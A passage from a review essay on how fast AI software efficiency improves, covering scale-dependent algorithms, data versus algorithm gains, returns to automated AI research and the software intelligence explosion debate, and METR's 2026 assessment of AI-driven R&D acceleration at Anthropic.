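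Other evidence suggests that *On the Origin* understates scale dependence. The paper treats the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a constant 2x. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one study that estimates the gain at 7x at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates it at 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP. Although the estimates differ, both studies find that the gain grows with compute.

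The finding that transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs do seems fairly secure, because an earlier study of speech models also found a steeper slope for transformers. The 21,400x figure is much less secure, because it compares today's models with a giant LSTM that nobody has trained.

### The nanoGPT experiments

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tried to sort innovations into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which give most of their benefit only in large runs. They tested five techniques on nanoGPT, an open-source version of GPT-2, at two model sizes, training each model for 50,000 steps. They measured the gain as the number of steps the baseline took to reach its final loss, divided by the number the modified model took to reach the same loss. If the modified model never reached that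 loss, they compared the two at the lowest loss it did reach.

| Technique | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary positional encoding | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| FlashAttention | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| All three of the above | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |

Sanderson and colleagues had classed the first three techniques as compute-independent and the attention variants in the last two rows as compute-dependent. (Attention is the step in which a transformer relates each token to the others.) FlashAttention shows almost no gain in the table because it saves time rather than FLOP. It changes how the chip moves data, which cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

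The highest combined gain, 3.5x, shows that a developer with little compute can still benefit from better algorithms. The results give weaker support for the classification. The combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, which is odd for advances meant to help equally at every scale. The two compute-dependent techniques improved with size but never beat the baseline. The larger model's results are also inconsistent, because sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.418 against 3.542), which should give a gain of at least 1 by the paper's definition. With only two model sizes and 50,000 steps, the experiment can't show how these gains would change at the frontier.

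### The case that data did most of the work

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that forecasters credit algorithms with gains that came from better data. His clearest example compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. The two have almost the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on a larger dataset with huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which is much closer to what benchmarks test. Llama 2 is probably better at recalling obscure web content, such as old forum posts, but benchmarks don't measure this.

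Millidge also notes that the data companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of which he believes came from large AI developers. He acknowledges some real algorithmic advances, above all reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but notes that these also needed good data. He concedes that he presents no detailed evidence, and he suggests training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on data from each of those years, with the same compute every time, to see where the gains come from.

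*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports an experiment close to that one. The team took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The collections ran from OpenWebText, which gathered pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered by a trained classifier. The team compared the models by their average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on one fixed text wouldn't be a fair measure for models trained on different data.

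At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both gave a measured gain of 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. If the two gains multiplied, the total would be 44x, with data supplying about 65% of it on a log scale. The team describes the two kinds of gain as mostly independent because adding a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But their compute savings overlap a lot, much as the components did in the MIT experiments.

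Experiments on small models probably overstate the value of good data. Small models have little capacity, so junk in the training text harms them more, whereas a large model can absorb it and still learn from the rest. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large run must then repeat. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering helped small runs but not large ones, and that with enough compute it was best not to filter at all. Small experiments understate the value of better recipes, because many of the improvements since 2019 stop large runs from becoming unstable or make long inputs practical, and these benefits don't show up at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

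Somewhat larger runs also suggest that the choice of web text matters less. *On the Origin* cites a comparison of datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. The best dataset saved 10x compute, according to its creators, but most of the common ones were within 3x of one another. None of these comparisons covers the expert-written and synthetic data that Millidge considers most important, because that data is mostly private.

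### Distillation and the boundary between data and algorithms

Some synthetic data comes from a stronger model. Training on it is a form of distillation, so counting only the new model's compute again exaggerates the gain. If a developer trains a teacher with 10²⁵ FLOP and then uses its output to train a student to the same level with 10²⁴ FLOP, efficiency appears to rise tenfold when only the student's compute is counted, but the two runs together took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

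Distillation could explain part of the million-fold puzzle, but Ho isn't convinced that the explanation works quantitatively. Some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress. On the other hand, capabilities improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

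It's also hard to separate improvements in data from improvements in algorithms. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely from games against itself. The algorithm generated all of the training data, so the data improved because the algorithm did. Reinforcement learning tasks raise the same difficulty, because they were of little use to language models until researchers had a method for training on them, and that method can't work without tasks.

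### Byrnes's breakdown

Byrnes, who says he has never trained a language model, sorts progress into five categories:

| Category | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | The transformer, with well-chosen settings, then probably under 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year |
| Methods for handling long inputs | Probably very important, but he has no figure |
| Tuning for particular hardware | Large at first, with a ceiling |
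| Data, including distillation | Important, but he has no general figure |
| New kinds of training and use, such as reasoning | Important, but not really a matter of efficiency |

The 10x estimate combines 2x to 3x for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5x for five smaller changes and a guess of 2x for everything the MIT experiments left out. Hardware tuning has a ceiling because no developer can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity. Published utilisation figures for large training runs support this view, staying between 30% and 55% from 2019 to 2025 as engineers spent much of their effort keeping ever larger clusters from slowing down.

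Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, a fall of about 600x in seven years. He suggests this could consist of 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from the learning algorithm, 2.5x from tuning and 8x from better data. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to fit the total and didn't test them separately. Without the hardware factor, the cost fell 100x, or about 1.9x a year.

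Byrnes disagrees with two well-known estimates. Relying on *On the Origin*, he thinks the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues found mostly reflects the transformer's growing advantage at scale. He also rejects Dario Amodei's guess of about 4x a year, which would compound to 16,000x over seven years. He suggests that Amodei may be counting some hardware gains twice. If a company buys more chips, its utilisation falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers restore it to 60%, someone might record a 1.5x software gain. But the growth in chips already accounts for the extra compute, since utilisation ended where it began. A commenter replies that Amodei was describing the current rate, not the seven-year average, and Byrnes has softened his wording in response.

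Byrnes's 10x may well be too low. Another commenter lists more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that the MIT team didn't test, including the Muon optimiser, which may be worth about 2x. One of the MIT researchers replies that their paper covers only 2012 to mid-2023, so many of these techniques fall outside it. The paper therefore explains the older estimate better than it describes progress since mid-2023.

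Byrnes and Millidge agree about data more than their different emphases suggest. Ho and colleagues measured loss on fixed texts, and training on mathematics problems does little to help a model predict Wikipedia. Data aimed at particular tasks can therefore account for much of the progress on benchmarks but only a small part of the 22,000x gain.

### Why the split has no unique answer

Suppose a developer switches from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP to a transformer trained with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The transformer uses 30 times as much compute, and an LSTM would need 26 times the transformer's compute to match it. Effective compute, measured in LSTM terms, has therefore grown 30 × 26 = 780 times.

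If the developer bought the compute first, the compute contributed 30x and the later switch to transformers contributed 26x. If the switch came first, it contributed only 6.3x, its value at the smaller scale, and the extra compute then contributed 124x. Software's share of the log growth is 49% if the compute came first and 28% if the switch did. The 21-percentage-point difference arises because the two changes reinforce each other, and it could be credited to either input. Averaging the two orders, as the Shapley value does, gives 38%, but that is only a convention for sharing the credit.

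The measured rate of software progress also depends on which old algorithm serves as the reference. The MIT team imagined developers training the same mixture-of-experts design with more compute each year. Compared with an LSTM, this unchanged design appears to improve by 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary modern transformer stays at 2x. Measurements against the LSTM could therefore show rapid software progress for years after people had stopped inventing new algorithms.

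It's less clear how much this affects the estimates in the previous section. A reply to Byrnes points out that Ho and colleagues had data on many transformers of different sizes from different years. If later models were no better than earlier ones of the same size, their method should in principle have found no progress. But the later models in the data also tend to be larger, and Ho now accepts that his earlier estimates didn't allow for scale dependence.

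Forethought uses the MIT figures to estimate how much of the gain depended on growing compute. From 2017 to 2025, the total gain was 21,400x, or about 3.5x a year. With training compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have been 155x, or about 1.9x a year. Nearly all of the 155x comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, so the rate from all other changes at that scale was much lower.

Post-training could depend on scale too. In several studies of reinforcement learning, small models stopped improving much earlier than large ones. Forethought thinks these methods probably gain strongly from scale, but nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute.

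A freeze in training compute wouldn't undo past software gains, but it would stop the part that depends on scale from growing. Effective compute would then take 5.5 years to grow a thousandfold if software kept improving at 3.5x a year, and 11 years at 1.9x. At 1.57x a year, the rate that *Pretraining progress is mostly data* measured for data and recipes together, it would take about 15 years, though that rate comes from small models and leaves out post-training.

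## Whether software can improve quickly without more hardware

The yearly rates in the previous section come from a period when people did the research. If AI systems did it instead, each gain in software efficiency would let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, and they might find the next gain sooner. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether this loop could accelerate progress without new hardware, an outcome they call a software intelligence explosion. The main obstacle is that improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

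### How research produces software progress

Economists model research as a production process, in which effort goes in and better technology comes out. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply the standard model to AI software:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \theta\,S^{\phi}\,F(E, L)^{\lambda}.$$

S is software efficiency, E is experiment compute, L is research labour (human or automated), and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The function F combines compute and labour into a single measure of research effort. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. When φ is below 1, each doubling of efficiency takes more effort than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the pace.

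Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of efficiency, $\theta S^{\phi-1}F^{\lambda}$. Suppose effort grows at a steady rate $g_F$ and efficiency at a steady rate $g_S$. The growth rate of efficiency can stay constant only if the drag from harder problems, $(1-\phi)g_S$, exactly cancels the push from extra effort, $\lambda g_F$. Therefore

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi} = \frac{g_S}{g_F}.$$

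This ratio, called the returns to software research (r), is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. If efficiency doubles every 8 months and cumulative input every 12 months, r is 1.5. Researchers can therefore estimate r from historical data, before any AI system can do software research itself.

### The threshold at r = 1

Eth and Davidson illustrate what r means for an automated laboratory by imagining AI researchers that each write one paper a month. The laboratory starts with one researcher. Two papers are enough to double software efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

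Now suppose that each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The second doubling requires three papers and lasts a month and a half, and each later one is shorter. The doubling times add up to eight months, by which point efficiency would be infinite. Physical limits would stop a real laboratory before then, but nobody knows how far away they are.

The general rule follows from the definition of r. For efficiency to double once, cumulative research input has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$, so each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the one before. Meanwhile, the number of AI researchers on the same chips has doubled. The ratio between one doubling time and the next is therefore

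$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}.$$

Each doubling of efficiency takes 0.79 times as long as the last if r is 1.5, 1.35 times as long if r is 0.7, and the same time if r is exactly 1. If the first doubling takes a month, an r of 1.5 implies infinitely many doublings in less than five months. With an r of 0.7, the first five doublings take about ten months and multiply efficiency by 32, and later ones keep getting slower.

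This formula leaves out duplicated work. Including it changes the exponent to λ(1/r − 1), so with λ = 0.5 the two ratios become 0.89 and 1.16. Both the acceleration and the slowdown are then more gradual, but the threshold is still r = 1.

Progress could also jump at the moment of automation, whatever the value of r. Eth and Davidson point out that the chips used to train a frontier model can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and expect that number to reach millions within a few years. They guess that automation would cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two months. The jump would be smaller if early systems needed a lot of thinking time. If a system takes thousands of seconds to match one second of expert thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

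### Estimates of r

The best-known estimates come from Tamay Besiroglu and others at Epoch AI. Eth and Davidson report these central values:

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision (training efficiency) | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

The Epoch group measured research input by the number of researchers in each field. Eth and Davidson give the most weight to computer vision, where the 5th to 95th percentile range for r is 0.8 to 2.4. They add that a preliminary internal Epoch analysis found r to be at least as high for language models. They also make a very rough calculation for algorithms in general. The median efficiency gain was 28% a year, and the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4.

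They then argue that the vision figure is too low for AI as a whole because it covers only training efficiency. Gains from post-training and from running models faster multiply with training gains, which might double r, and new capabilities that no efficiency measure captures might double it again. Their best guess is therefore 1 to 4. They cut this to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware, because past progress also relied on growing compute. Both doublings and the cut are judgements, and the resulting range includes values on both sides of the threshold.

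These estimates assume that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research institute, drops that assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He divides research into tasks, and AI systems can do a share α of them. Efficiency gains let the same chips do more work on the automated tasks, while capability gains raise α. An intelligence explosion needs both. Without capability gains, the tasks that only people can do limit research output. Under Tadepalli's calibration, even unlimited AI labour could multiply that output by at most $(1-\alpha)^{-2.56}$, which is about 6 when α is 50% and about 370 when it is 90%. Without efficiency gains, the laboratory has to spread a fixed stock of chips over more tasks as α rises.

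Capability and efficiency gains each have their own r, and progress accelerates only if both values are above 1. Tadepalli estimates from recent trends that r is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. Explosions occur in none of the fifth of simulations where it is slowest and in 85% of the fifth where it is fastest. The 49% is probably too high, because the model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training.

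Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of today's loop, which still includes people. They calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the increase has been roughly 9% per point since coding agents appeared, though it seems to be rising.

### Experiment compute

Estimates of r based on the number of researchers leave out the compute available to those researchers, which grew at the same time. Automated researchers could have far more ideas than they have the chips to test, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this as one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion.

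The objection depends on how well labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu use the standard formula

$$F = \left(\gamma E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}},$$

where γ is the weight on compute. When σ is exactly 1, this becomes $E^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$. Suppose the weights are equal and labour grows a hundredfold while compute stays the same. Research effort grows about 30-fold if σ is 2 and 10-fold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, it almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour can take it past 2. The ceiling isn't always so low. With σ at 5/6, it is 32 times the starting level, so a laboratory could speed up a great deal before it stalled.

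If σ is below 1, an explosion on fixed hardware is possible only if φ is above 1. Progress would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, labour can substitute for compute, and the condition is r > 1 as before. If σ is 1, only the labour component of research effort grows, so the condition becomes (1 − γ)r > 1.

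This last condition is demanding, as a rough calculation shows. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at frontier developers grew 2x to 3x a year, that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3x a year, and that salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. They recommend weighting the growth of each input by its share of spending. If staff grew 2.5x a year and everything else is counted as compute, research effort grew about 3x a year. In that case, r was about 1.0 if software efficiency improved 3x a year, and about 2.1 if it improved 10x. With a weight of one third on labour, an explosion would need an r above 3.

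To find out which case applies, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. A company that minimises its costs will use more compute per researcher as compute gets cheaper relative to wages. If the ratio of wages to compute prices rises by 1%, the company's ratio of compute to staff rises by σ%. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 across 27 firm-years, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

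They then measured experiment compute as the number of near-frontier experiments researchers can run, which is research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. This measure is appropriate if researchers learn mainly from experiments close to the size of a frontier model. Although compute got cheaper, frontier runs grew so much that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. With this measure, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

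Both estimates come from the same data, so it is hard to tell from the data which version is right, and the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. The first estimate is also fragile, because it fell to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when they calculated compute prices another way. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

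Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around a shortage of experiment compute:

- Better software makes each experiment cheaper, so the same chips can run more of them.
- Researchers can run small experiments and extrapolate. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.
- With plentiful AI labour, a laboratory could remove bugs before each run, stop the run as soon as the result was clear and analyse the results in more depth.
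- Research could shift towards prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolding (software around a model that lets it use tools or work in several steps), which take little compute to test.

The first of these doesn't help if the useful experiments have to be near the frontier. As Whitfill and Wu note, an efficiency gain improves frontier training runs and research runs in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Extrapolation doesn't always work either. Ho's Epoch AI essay cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were unsure how far several small experiments could replace a large one.

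Each new model also takes months to train. Eth and Davidson answer that a developer can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30x gain, it could train a model in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. If training runs keep getting shorter, training time would delay an explosion without preventing it.

### Innovations that need bigger training runs

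Because some innovations are scale-dependent, estimates of r may also attribute gains from larger training runs to researchers. Ho argues that essentially all existing models of a software intelligence explosion have this flaw. They include research labour, and sometimes experiment compute, but they don't treat growth in training compute as a source of software progress. If hardware were fixed, that part of the progress would stop, no matter how many AI researchers were working.

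Ho also sees a reason to raise the estimates of r. Some of them assume that software improves 3x a year, while he estimates 10x. Using 10x instead would multiply r by ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, if research input grew at the same rate either way. He is unsure of the net effect, but he now considers an explosion less likely than he did before. He puts the probability of software improving 100,000-fold in a year at about 15%. He thinks AI systems might find innovations that work well without more training compute. Progress could also come from better data, which may depend less on scale.

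Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but thinks the effect is small because of how AI companies probably measure progress. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the company records a 3.3x efficiency gain.

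Part of that gain comes from the larger run. To remove it, the company could train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this smaller model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5x. Since r is proportional to the growth rate of efficiency, the correction multiplies it by

$$\frac{\ln 2.5}{\ln 3.33} \approx 0.76,$$

a reduction of about a quarter.

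Lowering r by a quarter matters because the estimates are close to 1. The same correction would lower the computer vision estimate from 1.4 to about 1.1, and Tadepalli's efficiency estimate from 1.07 to 0.81. The bias can also be larger in public estimates that cover many years of growing compute. In the Forethought calculation from the previous section, holding training compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP cut the yearly gain from 3.5x to 1.9x, which would roughly halve r. Two months before his reply, Davidson suggested in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that r might halve, and thought this could very plausibly block an explosion. The milder view in his reply relies on a guess about how companies calculate figures they don't publish.

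Testing the new algorithms at the old scale may also remove only part of the bias. Whenever compute grew, researchers could look for algorithms suited to a scale nobody had worked at before, and some of these were easy to find. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that these easy discoveries would run out on fixed hardware, so returns could diminish faster than they did in the past. A comparison across one year of growing compute can't show how much faster they would diminish.

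### Data for automated research

Data could also limit automated research, especially if better data produced much of the past progress in software. In the Forethought article, Davidson argues that data limits would slow an explosion but not stop it. He isn't worried about the quantity of data, because better software reduces the amount needed for a given capability and researchers can reuse one dataset for any number of experiments.

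Davidson expects more trouble with data quality. Filtered text, expert demonstrations and tasks built from real software all draw on what people already know. Once AI systems surpass the best human experts, they will have to produce better examples themselves, which takes more thought and more compute. Davidson thinks this is possible, because it is easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it, and reinforcement learning already produces some data of this kind.

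New methods would bring another problem, which he calls a paradigm tax. Today's models are good at working with transformers because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and pieces of code about them. If an AI system invented a replacement, its successors would have only a few AI-written papers to learn from, and current models need many varied examples to master an idea. AI systems might match human researchers on existing methods and then fall behind them on methods that AI invented. To prevent this, developers would have to generate a lot of practice material or find ways to train models on fewer examples.

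Davidson's conclusion depends on data limits slowing every stage by about the same proportion. If every step takes 50% longer, the ratio between the lengths of successive steps doesn't change, so in the production function θ is smaller but r is the same. He would be surprised if data limits made an explosion take more than twice as long. But the slowdown might grow as AI systems move further beyond what people can demonstrate or check. In that case r would fall, and the acceleration could end.

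Sceptics also doubt that skill at AI research would carry over to other work. They argue that most skills require practice, and that the data needed to learn many jobs doesn't exist. A more efficient learning algorithm can't learn from missing data, and automated researchers can't easily simulate a job, or judge success at it, before they understand it. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests that AI will probably need new paradigms to learn from much less data.

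Davidson answers that learning algorithms transfer better than trained models do. The same algorithm can learn both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. He also calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, they would supply about 300 years of experience. Companies might refuse to share such recordings, since their private data often protects them from competitors. He thinks developers could persuade many of them by paying enough or by using each company's data only for that company's own AI systems.

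Even if the sceptics are right about other work, research could still accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues allow that progress could speed up only on narrow, easily checked tasks, such as optimising algorithms, while the wider economy changes much more slowly. Davidson accepts that a lack of data could also delay the automation of research. Developers have plenty of code to train on, but far less data showing good judgement about which experiments to run.

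### Dividing the work

A laboratory with enough chips and data might still be unable to use all its researchers at once. In the standard production function, a given percentage increase in effort has the same effect on the pace of progress whether the laboratory starts with ten researchers or ten billion. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. Today's engineers could not double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, however many there were, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

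Many steps of a training run have to happen in order, so extra chips let an AI laboratory run more experiments at once without making each one faster. Researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating one another and combine their results. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, therefore sets effective research input equal to the smaller of the research effort available and the amount that existing "parallelization technology" can use. One example of this technology is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on a single project.

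What happens after automation then depends on how fast parallelisation technology improves:

- If it keeps up with research inputs, the usual threshold for r still applies.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't go on accelerating.

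In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one.

AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell thinks this could produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers a laboratory can use. However, copies of one model also share its biases, so adding another copy contributes less than adding a researcher who thinks differently. Developers may eventually be able to make the copies more varied. Each AI researcher could also get better at choosing experiments, which would speed up research without adding more researchers. There is still very little research on how fast the limit on parallel work rises.

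### Experiments that could narrow the disagreement

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ directly, instead of inferring it from what companies chose to buy. In his Epoch AI essay, Ho proposes testing individual innovations in larger training runs, observing what happens to software progress when researchers run short of compute, and measuring progress in post-training.

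Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training nanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. At some group size, extra agents would mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast that limit can rise. The experiment has to separate the losses from duplication and interference from the slowdown caused by problems getting harder as the agents make progress.

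AI companies could supply some of the missing evidence much sooner. Davidson wants them to publish efficiency gains measured at the previous year's scale, which would show how much of their progress depended on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues ask how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing and how research spending is divided between staff, data, experiments and AI labour. Outsiders could use those figures to calculate r with compute counted as an input. But the figures would come from years when compute was growing, so Ho's test of researchers who run short of compute would come closer to the conditions of a software intelligence explosion, even at a small scale.

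## Evidence that AI systems are speeding up software progress

AI companies supply most of the public information about how much AI speeds up their own research, and outsiders can rarely check it. The main exception is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research.

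### What METR saw

METR's staff examined Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, the history of its efficiency gains, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and the results of internal surveys. METR's staff also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, though the most sensitive topics were off limits. Anthropic withheld data altogether in a few cases.

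The unreleased models affected the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that three of them finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos models and otherwise progressed at the old rate.

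### The rate of progress

METR measured AI capability with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

Other ways of doing the calculation give different answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports two of them, which appear in the second and third rows here:

| METR's estimate | Current rate relative to the earlier rate |
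|---|---|
| Anthropic's models only | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Other developers' models included | 1.4x |
| Range across ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Overall judgement | about 2x (1.3x or 3x would not be surprising) |

At 1.4x, a year brings as much progress as about 17 months did at the old rate. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, comparing the company with its own past exaggerates the acceleration. The lower figure probably understates it, because METR had unreleased models from Anthropic but not from its competitors, so the competitors' most recent progress is missing.

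The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that neither a program nor a language model can grade. METR's *Notes* describe a study of code that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. A gap like this distorts a growth rate only if it changes, as it would if models improved faster on checkable tasks than on other work.

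METR may also have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had risen further shortly before the assessment ended, and the index has sometimes understated how fast the models' real-world effects were growing.

### Why METR credits AI

Larger training runs could explain the acceleration only if training compute had started growing faster. Steady growth, such as fivefold every year, would have raised the index equally fast before and after October 2025. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute in each part of the process, and says it is confident that compute growth didn't speed up. Outsiders can't repeat the check, because Anthropic doesn't publish its training compute.

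That leaves software progress, which could have accelerated because of AI, more staff, more experiment compute, better data or a run of good ideas. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and the contributions simply add together, it would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. Interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but METR calls them hard to interpret.

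Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the 80% figure is too high because it overlooks the compute that Anthropic uses for research. When AI makes researchers faster, the company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for testing their ideas. Tadepalli uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{R\&D compute})^{0.45}.$$

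If AI triples the effective amount of labour and the company also triples its research compute, software progress triples. Tripling labour alone would raise it only 1.8x. Labour therefore accounts for 55% of the gain on a log scale, and applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44%. Tadepalli's estimate is also below 50%.

Crediting AI with the extra compute, on the grounds that Anthropic bought it because of AI, is reasonable when explaining the past year. But a software intelligence explosion has to happen on roughly fixed hardware, where a laboratory couldn't add research compute each time its researchers got faster. Tadepalli's split is therefore more useful for thinking about such an explosion, though the size of the correction depends on how much Anthropic's research compute grew.

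### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that the redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. The analysis of possible bottlenecks is also missing. METR says it saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and isn't confident in this conclusion.

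METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Even the people who saw the evidence disagreed about it. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints a reply by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. McCandlish writes that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up research. He defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He promises that Anthropic will publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

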